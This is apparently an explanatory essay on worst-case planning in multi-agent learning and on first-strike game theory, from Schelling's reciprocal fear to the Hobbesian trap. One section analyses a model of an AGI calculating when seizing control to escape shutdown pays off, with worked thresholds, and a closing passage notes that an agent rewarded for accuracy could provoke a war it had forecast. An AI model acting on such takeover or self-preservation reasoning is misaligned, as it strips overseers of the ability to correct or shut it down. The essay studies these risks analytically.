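The first-strike game fits this form if the probability of striking is treated as an action. If A strikes with probability x and B with probability y, A's expected payoff is 10 − 4x − 10y + 6xy. Suppose A is peaceful, so x is 0, and B strikes with probability 0.05. A's payoff falls by 10 for each unit increase in y, so the algorithm raises y by 10α in its worst-case calculation. With α at 0.01, y becomes 0.15 and A still does best to stay peaceful. With α at 0.07, y becomes 0.75, above the strike threshold of 2/3, so training moves A towards attacking.

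B would lower y instead, but M3DDPG trains A against a higher y. B's own payoff is 10 − 4y − 10x + 6xy, so against a peaceful A it loses 4 for each unit increase in y.

In practice, Li and colleagues usually scale each push to a fixed length, α, because gradients can change size sharply during training. In the example above, A would then switch to attacking only if α were above about 0.62. They choose α from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and setting it to 0 gives the original MADDPG. They expected to need to alter only competitors' actions, but found that smaller pushes to teammates' actions also improved the learned policies.

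Li and colleagues report that M3DDPG beat MADDPG in four simulated environments that mix cooperation and competition. They acknowledge that these environments are generally not zero-sum and that the adversaries may have aims other than disrupting the learner. To test the worst case, they therefore trained new adversaries whose reward was the negative of the learner's.

A single step can also miss the worst case because, as *ROMAX* (2021) points out, it finds only the worst action nearby. A policy trained this way may therefore do badly against an opponent with a very different strategy, a limitation Li and colleagues also list. The method is still used as a defence. *SAJA* (2025) adapts it for agents that share a critic and alters all their actions with a single joint perturbation.

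### When every agent distrusts the environment

In a robust Markov game, each agent plans for the worst-case behavior of the environment, rather than of the other agents. Jiao and Li define an agent's robust value as its return under whichever transition probabilities in the uncertainty set are worst for that agent. In a robust Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its robust value by changing only its own policy. The worst-case probabilities can differ between agents, so two agents in the same game may be planning for incompatible environments.

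Jiao and Li use a form of uncertainty set called contamination. A model gives the estimated probabilities, and a share R of them may be replaced by anything at all. The worst replacement always leads to the lowest-value state, so the agent values its next state at

(1 − R) × (expected value under the model) + R × (value of the worst state).

They study how many samples an algorithm needs to come within a margin ε of an equilibrium. For a game of H steps with S states, in which agent i has A_i actions, their algorithm needs a number roughly proportional to

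H³ × S × (sum of the A_i) × min(H, 1/R) / ε².

In two-player zero-sum games, the method finds a robust Nash equilibrium. In other games, it finds a looser kind of equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate their random choices. The paper also proves that no method can need substantially fewer samples if the number of agents is fixed. An earlier 2024 result by Shi and colleagues, for robust Nash equilibria, has a sample bound that grows with the product of the agents' numbers of actions instead of their sum. With five agents and ten actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is 100,000.

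The formula also implies that pessimism above a certain level reduces the data needed for learning. In a 100-step game, an R of 0.1 requires a tenth of the data that a tiny R does. An agent that assumes it could fall into the worst state at every step gives little weight to the distant future, so errors about that future matter less.

The worst state also has the same value whichever action the agent takes, so this kind of contamination works like a heavier discount on future rewards and doesn't by itself favour attack. This changes when the uncertainty is about another agent's next action, because striking and waiting then have different worst cases.

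### The other agent's goals disappear

| Method | What the adversary controls | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Markov decision process | Transition probabilities | The uncertainty set |
| Robust adversarial training | Forces on the agent's body | The forces available to it |
| Offline pessimism | Errors in value estimates | The amount of data |
| Minimax-Q and foe-Q | The opponent's actions | Only the rules of the game |
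| Paranoid search | All other players' moves | Only the rules of the game |
| M3DDPG | Shifts in other agents' actions | The step size α |
| Robust Markov game | Transition probabilities, separately for each agent | The uncertainty level R |

In every row, the adversary's aim is the negative of the learner's return. Ice, wind and a thin data set have no aims for this to replace, but when the adversary stands in for another agent, the algorithm discards that agent's actual aims. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) states that, under M3DDPG's objective, the behaviour of all the other agents depends only on the negative of the learner's reward. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) likewise describes the training partners in M3DDPG as adversaries who choose their actions to minimise the learner's return.

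The substitution is harmless if the other agent's real aims would lead to the same action, as they do in Matching Pennies. In the first-strike game, a benign B does best to wait if A waits. If B's payoffs were instead the negative of A's, B would get −10 by waiting and 0 by striking, so it would strike. Foe-Q calculates its policy as if B had these negated payoffs.

A robust Markov decision process can do the same thing indirectly. If its designer treats other agents as part of the environment and makes the uncertainty set wide enough to cover anything they might do, the worst case includes a deliberate attack. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (2018) describes an agent as choosing whether to attribute adversarial or friendly qualities to an unfamiliar environment.

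### Why researchers accept the substitution

Worst-case methods give a guarantee even when the agent's model is wrong. If the true transition probabilities lie anywhere in the uncertainty set, the agent's expected return is at least its robust value, which is the lowest expected return over the set. This matters to engineers who train a system in a simulator and then use it in the real world. Jiao and Li point to evidence that even a small mismatch between the two can cause catastrophic drops in performance. *Robust Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* reports that its algorithm did better than several that ignore model errors, in both cooperative and competitive environments.

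The guarantee holds only if the agent has learned the payoffs correctly, and caution can hinder that learning. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) found that minimax-Q failed to earn even the game's maxmin value in 28.9 per cent of its runs. Of the algorithms tested, only random play failed more often. Minimax-Q did especially poorly against copies of itself.

Worst-case methods also protect against exploitation. Littman tested his algorithm with a simple two-player soccer game on a grid of 20 squares. He trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, froze them, and then trained a challenger to beat each one. The minimax policies won 35 and 37.5 per cent of their games against the challengers, while the Q-learning policies never scored. With enough training, the minimax policies should have broken even.

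Littman attributes much of that gap to randomness in the minimax policies' moves. Q-learning settles on predictable moves, and in this game a defender can learn to block any predictable attack, so the test does not show how much pessimism itself helped. Against a simple hand-written opponent, pessimism had no consistent advantage. The minimax policies won about half their games, while one Q-learning policy won 76 per cent and the other 26 per cent.

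Littman argues that an agent that keeps adapting to its opponent may still need a worst-case rule, because a devious opponent could lead it to learn a poor policy and then exploit it. In security, attackers do adapt to defences. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, give the example of fraudsters who learn that large transactions attract attention and switch to several small ones. They also tested a spam filter against an attacker who adds one word common in legitimate mail to each spam message. The share of spam the filter missed rose from 19 to 50 per cent.

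A spammer gains when the filter fails, so a worst-case model of the spammer is roughly right. Rios Insua and colleagues object to a different assumption in the usual game-theoretic methods, that each side knows the other's payoffs. They consider it doubtful in security, where attackers hide information, and propose that the defender use probabilities to forecast the attacker's behaviour. Their objection doesn't apply to the maxmin rule, which doesn't use the other side's payoffs.

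The substitution also makes training more stable. When several agents learn at once, each one's best policy changes as the others change theirs, and the policies can keep shifting without ever settling. According to *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies*, the minimax objective removes this problem because the behaviour it assumes for the other agents doesn't depend on what they have learned.

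### How much pessimism leads to an attack

Most of the methods in the table have a setting that controls how much the adversary can do, so a designer can choose a level of robustness between full trust in the model and full worst-case planning. Whether the resulting agent attacks depends on that setting and on the stakes.

Suppose A estimates the chance that B will strike at 0.05, and applies contamination to that estimate. A share e of the forecast may be replaced by the worst case, which is that B strikes. A then plans as if the chance of attack were

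0.05 × (1 − e) + e.

This is the formula that Eichberger and colleagues use for ambiguity, with e as the degree of pessimism and optimism set to zero. With e at 0.1, A plans for a 14.5 per cent chance of attack. Waiting is then worth 8.55 and striking 5.42, so A waits. A strikes only when the planned-for chance exceeds 2/3, so a designer would have to set e, the share of the forecast that the adversary can rewrite, above about 0.65.

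That figure can be much lower when the stakes are higher. If A's payoff from being struck while waiting is −40 instead of 0, the strike threshold falls to 4/46, or about 0.087. A planner that trusts its estimate still waits, since waiting is worth 7.5 and striking 5.8, but an e of about 0.04 is enough to make a planner attack.

| A's payoff if struck while waiting | Strike threshold | e above which A attacks |
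|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| −10 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| −40 | 0.087 | 0.04 |
| −74 | 0.05 | 0 |

In the last row the threshold equals A's estimate, so even a planner with no added pessimism is indifferent between waiting and striking.

A designer may set e to 0.05 as an ordinary safety margin, which it would be for the delivery robot, but in the first-strike game with a payoff of −40 it makes a peaceful agent attack. A has some reason to attack, because an estimate of 5 per cent could easily be 4 points too low, in which case striking does have the higher expected payoff. But the estimate could equally be too high, and the rule gives that possibility no weight. The calculation also keeps B's behaviour fixed whatever A does, although B may be running the same calculation about A.

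## Reciprocal fear: how two agents that want peace both come to attack

In the first-strike game, an agent that knows it faces a worst-case planner should strike, because the planner certainly will. The decision is harder for an agent that only suspects an attack, or suspects that the other side suspects one. Thomas Schelling asked how far such suspicions can reinforce each other in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, and again in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960).

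Schelling's example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Schelling suspected that a temptation too small to cause an attack by itself might grow through these cycles of expectation until it did. He called this a "multiplier" effect and asked whether it could happen to rational players.

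### What Schelling's models support

Schelling first tried listing the probabilities one by one: the chance that the other player really wants to attack, the chance that he thinks I want to, the chance that he thinks I think he wants to, and so on. He gave this up because no rule generates the list, so each entry is a separate guess, and a player runs out of time or stamina long before reaching the end.

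His second model gives each player a probability of attacking without good reason, whether from irrationality, an accident, or payoffs that differ from what everyone supposed. Both players know both probabilities. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. With these payoffs, the strike threshold is 1/2.

Suppose each player has a 20 per cent chance of attacking for no good reason. Choosing peace then has an expected payoff of 0.64 and choosing to attack has one of 0.4, so both choose peace. If the chance is 80 per cent for each, the payoffs are 0.04 for peace and 0.1 for attacking, so both attack. If the chance is above 50 per cent for only one player, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks too.

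The model therefore has no multiplier, because the original probabilities of attack either stay the same or jump to certainty. When each player has a 20 per cent chance of attacking, the risk is too low to justify a first strike, and both players know it. Neither has to worry that the other will strike out of fear, so mutual suspicion doesn't raise the risk above 20 per cent. Schelling got the same result when he let the players move in turn.

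This calm depends on both players weighing probabilities. A worst-case planner strikes if there is any chance of an irrational attack, however small. If the other player knows this, it attacks as well.

### Nervousness and false alarms

Schelling did find a multiplier when he stopped treating attack as a decision. Suppose the householder's finger is more likely to slip the more frightened he is, and the burglar's is too. Each man's chance of shooting now rises with the other's. If each has a 2 per cent chance of shooting when calm, plus half of whatever chance the other has, the probabilities go from 2 to 3 to 3.5 per cent and settle at 4. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead, they settle at 20 per cent. If each adds the whole of it, they never settle and somebody shoots. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

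A calm government can get into the same position through its warning system. The system can mistake an incoming aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an aircraft, and for a given budget, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly demand less proof before it retaliates, which makes it more likely to attack in response to a false alarm. The other side is then in more danger, so it demands less proof too.

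Schelling shows that this process settles only if each side's reaction to the other is weak enough. Even then, both sides end up worse off than they need be. In the symmetric version, each side's expected payoff is the probability that neither side attacks. If neither would ever attack on purpose but each has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, each expects 0.81. With no warning systems, each would expect 1. The two governments are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and an agreement on how long officers must wait to be sure is hard to enforce because neither side can see how long the other's officers wait. Scrapping the systems also works only if a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace. Otherwise, the risk of detection deters both sides from trying one.

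A planner that considers only the case in which the other side attacks will set its warning system to catch every attack, however many false alarms result. In Schelling's model, this planner would be the most dangerous neighbour to have, even though it would never deliberately attack without a warning.

### A few committed aggressors

In Schelling's second model, each player knows the other's payoffs and how likely the other is to attack without reason. Baliga and Sjöström drop the assumption that players know each other's payoffs, and the multiplier appears in a model in which every player calculates whether to attack.

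Two sides each hold half of a disputed resource worth 1 in total. If only one side attacks, it wins the whole resource with probability 0.5 + θ, where θ is the advantage of striking first. If both attack, each is equally likely to strike first. Any war reduces each side's payoff by φ. Attacking also reduces a side's payoff by an amount that is particular to that side and that the other side can't see, which could represent political risk or moral reluctance.

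Suppose that war costs each side 0.25 and that the private costs of attacking are spread evenly between 0 and 0.28. When θ is 0.26, attacking a peaceful neighbour gains 0.01 before the private cost, so only the 3.6 per cent of sides with a private cost below 0.01 would attack whatever they expected the other side to do. But others know that such sides exist, and the risk of facing one makes attack the better choice for sides with private costs slightly above 0.01. The share that attacks then rises to 6.8 per cent, which leads sides with somewhat higher costs to attack too. The share rises to 9.6 per cent and continues to grow until it reaches a third.

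| First-strike advantage θ | Would attack whatever they expected | Attack in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.26 | 3.6% | 33% |
| 0.27 | 7.1% | 67% |
| 0.28 | 10.7% | 100% |

The multiplier here is a little over nine until every side attacks, as in the bottom row. Nine in ten of those sides would have kept the peace with a neighbour they trusted. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that even if the wicked were few, the righteous would have to suspect everyone, because they could not tell who was wicked.

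Baliga and Sjöström prove that even a share of committed aggressors close to zero can lead everyone to attack if two conditions hold. First, nobody is so averse to attacking that they would wait even if sure of being attacked. Second, agents' private costs of attacking are not too tightly bunched, which rules out a peaceful equilibrium.

How far the fear spreads also depends on how similar the sides are. If private costs ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 0.28, and θ were 0.3, then 5 per cent would be committed aggressors and 6.7 per cent in total would attack. Most sides in that population would find attacking too costly even if they were sure of being attacked, and their restraint reassures the rest. The model therefore shows that a few aggressors can be enough to start a war between peaceful sides, but not that this usually happens.

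### Adding worst-case planners

The aggressors who start this process want something their neighbours have, but an agent that strikes out of caution changes everyone else's calculations in the same way. Here is an example with invented numbers.

In a large hypothetical population, members meet in pairs and play the first-strike game. Ten per cent always strike. The other 90 per cent are benign, and each of them strikes only if the chance of meeting an attacker reaches its threshold. These thresholds are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1. Everyone knows these proportions. The chance of meeting an attacker is 10 per cent, below every benign agent's threshold, so no benign agent strikes.

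Now suppose some of the benign agents become worst-case planners.

- If they make up 5 per cent of the population, 15 per cent always strike. That is still below 20 per cent, so the fear goes no further.
- If they make up 15 per cent, 25 per cent always strike. This passes the lowest threshold, so the most nervous benign agents join in and the share rises to about 30 per cent. That passes more thresholds and brings the share to 34 per cent. More than half are striking after seven rounds and more than 90 per cent after 32, and the share keeps climbing towards everyone.

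The tipping point comes when 20 per cent of the population always strikes. Below that, the population is quite resilient. With 15 per cent always striking, even a panic that convinced everyone that half the population was about to strike would die down, because fewer than half would have thresholds low enough to act on it. Above 20 per cent, striking spreads until there is general war. A population with no aggressors but 25 per cent worst-case planners also ends in general war.

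In practice nobody knows the proportions exactly, and people may stop reacting long before round 32. The illustration also assumes that there are agents at every threshold between 0.2 and 1. If the most nervous agents had a threshold of 0.3, 25 per cent would not be enough to start the process.

### Can peaceful agents recognise each other?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd objected to this line of reasoning in a 1997 paper subtitled "Why security seekers do not fight each other". Peaceful agents can often show that they are peaceful by doing things a hostile agent would not do. Baliga and Sjöström set out a version of the argument in which each side first decides whether to mobilise its forces. Mobilising does not in itself make a side worse off, but a side that has not mobilised cannot attack. Each side sees whether the other has mobilised before choosing between peace and war.

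A committed aggressor always mobilises. A peaceful side that doesn't mobilise is defenceless if the other side turns out to be an aggressor, but it gives a peaceful counterpart no reason to strike. Baliga and Sjöström show that the most reluctant fighters will take this risk if aggressors are rare enough.

Signalling can make peace much more likely. Suppose θ is 0.3 and the other numbers are as before. War is certain if the sides cannot signal. If they can choose whether to mobilise, there is an equilibrium in which about 30 per cent do, including the 18 per cent who are aggressors. Two sides drawn at random then keep the peace about two times in three. Two peaceful sides fight each other only if both mobilised, which happens in between 1 and 2 per cent of all encounters.

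Talk can help even when it commits neither side to anything. In a 2004 paper, Baliga and Sjöström let both sides send a friendly or tough message before they act. Aggressors send friendly messages, and so do the most reluctant fighters, who keep the peace if they get a friendly message back. The sides in between, who are peaceful but quick to attack, send tough messages because they care most about finding out what the other side will do so that they can match it. The messages separate these sides from the most reluctant fighters, which stops the fear from spreading between them. This works only if aggressors are rare and some of the peaceful sides are very averse to war.

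Kydd's objection shows that peaceful agents can avoid the trap, but only if they are willing to accept some risk. A worst-case planner won't risk a surprise attack it can't answer, which is the worst that can happen to an unmobilised side, so it always mobilises and looks just like an aggressor to its neighbours. It can safely wait if the other side has visibly not mobilised, because that side can't attack. But two worst-case planners will both mobilise, and each will then see a mobilised opponent and attack.

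### Small differences in what each side sees

Peace can also break down when the two sides have different information about their situation, even if both are sure of each other's preferences. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) study two groups that choose in each period whether to attack. As long as neither attacks, both receive the benefits of peace and the game continues. An attack by either starts a war and ends the game. Let F be a group's payoff from launching a surprise attack, W its payoff if both attack at once, and S its payoff if it suffers a surprise attack, where F > W > S.

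If both groups know exactly how much peace is worth, peace can last as long as F is no greater than the value of permanent peace. The other two payoffs do not matter, because nobody expects a surprise attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel then suppose that each group gets its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the benefits of peace and attacks if the estimate is too low. A group whose estimate falls right at the cut-off has to reckon that the other's is as likely to be below it as above, which makes the chance of an attack about one half. Peace now has to be worth keeping at even odds, and for two equally armed groups this requires

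F + W − S < the value of permanent peace.

The condition is the same however accurate the estimates are, as long as they are not perfect. It is the risk-dominance test applied to lasting peace. The first-strike game meets this condition, but it would not if the victim of a surprise attack lost more than 2 (S below −2). Even then, mutual peace would still be an equilibrium between groups with perfect information.

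In this formula, F measures greed and W − S measures fear. Weapons make war worse for everyone, which reduces F, but they can also make a surprise attack so devastating that W − S grows faster than F shrinks. The payoffs below are invented to show this pattern, with permanent peace worth 10.

| Weapons | F | W | S | F + W − S | Does peace survive small doubts? | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
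| Light | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 | Yes | 0.67 |
| Intermediate | 5 | 1 | −6 | 12 | No | 0.42 |
| Extreme | −50 | −59 | −60 | −49 | Yes | 0.98 |

With perfect information, peace would be possible in all three rows, and each step up in weapons would make it safer. Chassang and Padro i Miquel offer the table's pattern as a way to reconcile two common beliefs, that nuclear weapons helped prevent a direct war between the superpowers and that semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa. They do not test it against data on either.

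Two of their other results also depend on fear. Unequal strength can make peace easier, because the stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker one gains little by launching one. The weaker group still needs enough weapons to make conquest unattractive. A promise to send peacekeepers, even if they would arrive late, can also prevent a war by limiting what the victim of a surprise attack stands to lose. With perfect information, the same promise would only encourage attackers, because it would shorten the war that would otherwise punish them.

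A maxmin player attacks in every row of the table, because Chassang and Padro i Miquel assume that W is always greater than S. In the last row, it starts a war in which it loses 59 to avoid the risk of losing 60 by waiting.

### Secure retaliation

That row has a strike threshold close to 1 because a surprise attack there gains so little. Schelling thought this kept the nuclear balance stable. Two gunfighters in a Western endanger each other because whoever shoots first survives. If each were sure to live long enough to shoot back with unimpaired aim, neither would gain by drawing early or have much reason to fear that the other would. He argued that stability depends on whether each side's forces could survive an attack and strike back, not on their size. Two hundred bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one.

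By this reasoning, a weapon accurate enough to destroy missiles in their shelters is more dangerous than one that can hurt only people, because being able to damage the other side's striking force gives its owner a reason to strike first. Schelling also gives a case in which a player benefits from losing its own ability to surprise. Suppose one player has a 60 per cent chance of attacking irrationally and the other, steadier player has a 20 per cent chance. The steadier player expects 0.2 from attacking and 0.12 from waiting, so it attacks, the first player foresees this, and both end up with 0. If the steadier player could not achieve surprise, it would expect 0 from attacking and 0.08 from waiting, so it would wait and both would be better off.

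Reciprocal fear need not end in war if both sides can retaliate after a surprise attack, at least between agents who weigh probabilities. If both sides' forces in the first-strike game were so hard to destroy that a surprise attacker got 2.5 instead of 6, and its victim 1.5 instead of 0, the strike threshold would rise from 2/3 to about 0.94. If surprise made no difference, the threshold would be 1.

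It does much less to restrain a worst-case planner, which still strikes because 2 is more than 1.5. Only forces that made surprise completely useless would remove its reason to attack, and few real weapons systems could guarantee that.

### When agents reason about each other's intentions

Schelling's players could stop after one layer of suspicion because they knew the basic probabilities. Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulate civilisations in space that know much less. These civilisations have trouble understanding each other's messages and cannot be sure of each other's motives.

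Each civilisation has a location and a technology level, which grows slowly at first, then fast, then levels off. The level determines how far it can see and attack. In each time step, one randomly chosen civilisation can attack another, hide some of the signs of its technology, or do nothing. An attack destroys the target if the attacker is stronger and close enough, and fails otherwise. A destroyed civilisation incurs a penalty of 1 and starts again from nothing. Attacking also carries a penalty, which mainly represents moral reluctance, and hiding can carry one too.

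The civilisations differ in how deeply they reason. At level 0 a civilisation acts at random. At level 1 it assumes that the others act at random, and at level 2 it assumes that they reason at level 1. A level-1 civilisation can fear a random attack but not one motivated by fear, because it assumes that the others have no intentions. A level-2 civilisation can work out that its own growth might alarm another.

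Kuusela and Roy find that civilisations often attack when they don't care about each other's welfare and believe that the others don't either. Civilisations that would prefer not to destroy anyone can also attack first if they are unsure whether a growing neighbour will want to threaten them later. Such an attack is closer to preventive than preemptive. Kuusela and Roy conclude that reasoning about others' reasoning reinforces the Hobbesian trap.

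Their set-up leaves out much of what might hold an attacker back. Attacks and observations happen instantly at any distance, and a successful attack leaves no survivors to take revenge. Kuusela and Roy acknowledge the counterargument that the uncertainties of a real interstellar attack would deter it: the target might have overtaken the attacker by the time the weapon arrived, part of it might survive, or a third civilisation might notice and decide it didn't want such a neighbour. Their agents also reason no deeper than level 2, so the simulation can't show whether deeper reasoning would make matters worse or, as in Schelling's model, make no difference.

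### An AI and its overseers

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers a confrontation between humans and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine with broad abilities at or above the human level. The AGI earns a reward r in each period, but humans shut it down with probability p per period. It can seize control at a one-off cost C, after which nobody can switch it off. With γ as its discount factor, its gain from seizing control is

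−C + γr/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1 per cent per period, the AGI gains by seizing control if doing so means giving up less than about 49 periods of reward. Saklakov argues informally that if the AGI's gain from seizing control is zero or more, no peaceful equilibrium exists, because the humans will foresee the takeover and try to shut the AGI down first. If the gain is negative, peace can be an equilibrium.

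In the model, a takeover always succeeds, both sides know each other's incentives, and the chance of a shutdown never changes. Because that chance is fixed, the model leaves out reciprocal fear. Suppose the AGI loses 50 periods of reward by seizing control, so that at a 1 per cent risk of shutdown it slightly prefers to cooperate. If nervous overseers raise the risk to 2 per cent, seizing control gives it a net gain of about 15 periods. Saklakov notes that the AGI's incentive would grow if it expected an imminent attack, but holds that incentive fixed in the analysis. So the model fits a predator and a well-informed target better than two parties that are afraid of each other.

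### Agents that nobody has noticed

All the models so far have a fixed list of players. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) asks what happens when an agent can't know that its list is complete. The paper starts from the Dark Forest argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, that a civilisation should strike any other it detects. Dam examined sixteen treatments of this kind of decision and found that ten assume a known set of players.

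In Dam's model, an agent that wants to survive as long as possible has located another agent. It can strike that agent, collaborate with it, or do neither. There may also be agents it has not observed, which may attack it, help it, or strike the located agent. Their actions can depend on what the first agent does.

The case for striking is strongest when the located agent is known to attack in every later period. Suppose there are two later periods. The agent that located it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a period in which nobody attacks it, and its own strike succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The aggressor's attacks succeed 99 per cent of the time. If nobody else acts, striking gives the agent an expected 2.63 periods of life out of three, compared with 1.91 from doing nothing, a gain of 0.72.

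Now suppose an unseen third party is about to destroy the aggressor anyway, and will then help the agent if it has held back and attack it if it has struck. Holding back would be better. Nothing the agent has observed rules this out, so it can't know that striking is right even against a proven aggressor. It has to ask how likely it is that an unseen agent will act. Dam proves that the course that is best when nobody else acts stays best, whatever the agent believes about unseen parties, exactly as long as it puts that probability no higher than

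m / (m + a(n − 1)),

where m is the advantage of that course when nobody else acts, a is the chance of getting through an undisturbed period, and n is the number of later periods. In the example this is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.9), or 0.445.

The limit is below one half for every course of action in every such case. It falls as the agent looks further ahead, to 0.398 over six later periods and 0.039 over two hundred. So if an argument for striking first assumes nothing about unseen agents, there is some belief that gives an even chance of one of them acting and makes another course better.

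Dam gives several exceptions. The result does not apply to an agent that knows every other course would destroy it. The limit is higher for an agent that can rule out unseen parties close enough to react quickly. In the six-period example, it rises from 0.398 to 0.768 as the earliest possible reaction moves from the first later period to the fifth. If the agent knows everything about the agent it has located and can also rule out help from unseen parties, the limit for collaborating can approach 1, while the limits for striking and for doing neither stay below one half.

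The result also undermines arguments for restraint that assume nothing about unseen agents, because they fail the same test. Dam says the results don't favor any course of action. A 50% chance of a witness makes striking worse under some beliefs about the witness but not all, so an argument for restraint on this ground also needs a reason to expect witnesses to punish attackers.

Witnesses could even make striking safer. In one of Dam's examples, a strong unseen attacker will go after the agent if it does nothing. If the agent strikes, it reveals itself to a second, weaker attacker, which attacks first. The strong attacker is then less sure the agent will still be there, so it uses its single attack elsewhere. The agent poses no threat to either attacker, yet it expects to last 4.87 periods out of seven if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

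## Why a worst-case planner ignores its own effect on others

In Dam's model, what other agents do can depend on what the first agent does. Most worst-case planners have no room for this. They solve

max over π of min over σ in U of u(π, σ),

where π is the planner's policy, σ is the other agent's, and U is the uncertainty set. The robust Bellman equation does the same one state at a time. The designer writes down U first. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treats robust planning as a two-player game, in which the opponent can react to π, but only by choosing from a set that π cannot change. A friendly gesture removes nothing from U and a threat adds nothing to it, so reassurance has no value and provocation has no cost.

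Suppose that A plans to wait in the first-strike game, and that its set allows a probability of attack up to 0.4. Before the game, A can either reassure B by pulling back its troops, which lowers A's payoff by 0.5, or arm, which lowers none of its payoffs and raises its payoff from 0 to 1.5 if B strikes while A waits. The table compares the fixed set with one that depends on A's conduct. The limits of 0.1 and 0.8 are invented.

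| A's preparation | Fixed set: chance of attack up to | Worst-case payoff | Conduct-dependent set: chance of attack up to | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 6 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Reassure B | 0.4 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 8.5 |
| Arm | 0.4 | 6.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

With the fixed set, A arms. With the conduct-dependent set, arming is the worst of the three choices and reassurance the best. (Waiting beats striking in every row.)

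Like a worst-case planner, an agent that maximises its expected payoff against a single fixed forecast ignores its own effect on B. But this agent sees no benefit in arming if it forecasts that B will certainly wait, whereas a worst-case planner always has an attack to arm against in the set of possibilities it considers.

### How arming can bring on an attack

The numbers in the last two columns should come from B's own reasoning. Suppose B is benign and thinks there is a 0.5 chance that A will attack. That is below B's strike threshold of 2/3, so B waits. A then arms as a precaution, and B sees it. B believes that agents planning an attack arm with probability 0.9 and peaceful agents with probability 0.3. Its new estimate of the chance of attack is

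(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

Waiting is now worth 2.5 to B and striking is worth 3, so B strikes. A's fear of an attack has led B to make one it had not originally intended.

A had counted on at least 6.6 but gets 1.5. Its uncertainty set was accurate when it planned, because B was going to wait, but A's own precaution made the set wrong. To keep robust planning's guarantee, the set would have to cover everything B might do in response to anything A does. In this game, that means every probability of B striking from 0 to 1, and a planner with that set strikes.

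Arming doesn't always provoke a strike. Here it triples B's estimated odds that A will attack, from 1:1 to 3:1, and B strikes once the odds pass 2:1. B would not have struck if its initial estimate of the probability of an attack had been below 0.4, or if peaceful agents armed more than half as often as attackers. If A had stayed unarmed, B's estimate would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.125.

If B knows that A always arms, whatever A intends, B learns nothing from seeing A's weapons. Its estimate stays at 0.5, it goes on waiting, and A keeps its protection. So the trouble comes from what B infers from the weapons, and A could prevent it by making its habit known in advance. An explanation afterwards would be less convincing, since an attacker would offer the same one. But a planner with a fixed set has no reason to make the effort to explain itself, because an explanation doesn't improve its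 worst case.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A bank that thinks a loan applicant is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction* to introduce performative predictions, which influence the outcome they are meant to predict.

Ordinary machine learning looks for the model θ with the smallest average loss on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with D(θ), the data that would arise if the decision-maker acted on model θ. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller average loss when each is tested on the data it would itself produce. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a smaller average loss on the data that the first model produces. Someone who keeps retraining on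 the latest data will stop at a stable model, which may not be optimal.

In the first-strike game the gap between the two can be very wide. Suppose B observes A's policy over many encounters and gives the best reply to it. Since each agent does best to match the other, always striking and always waiting are both stable policies for A, but one yields 2 and the other 10. An agent that starts out striking will never retrain its way out of the war, even though its forecast of attack is correct every time. (The next section is about forecasts that are false and survive anyway.)

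Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model, close to the optimal one, if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The response has a sensitivity of at most ε if moving the model's parameters θ by some distance shifts the data by at most ε times that distance. For a loss function with smoothness β and curvature γ, the condition is ε < γ/β. B's reaction in the first-strike game fails any such condition because B switches from waiting to striking as soon as its belief crosses 2/3. Retraining can also fail to converge. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

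An optimal forecast can be a bad guide to action if it aims only at accuracy. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose bias shifts further in whatever direction the model forecasts. With illustrative numbers, the chance of heads is 70 per cent before any forecast, and the stable forecast is 75 per cent, which is exactly right once it has had its effect. The performatively optimal forecast is 83 per cent. It overstates the true chance, which is then about 77 per cent, because exaggerating makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Similarly, an agent rewarded only for accuracy could do well by provoking a war that it had forecast. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that the loss function can also reward favourable outcomes.

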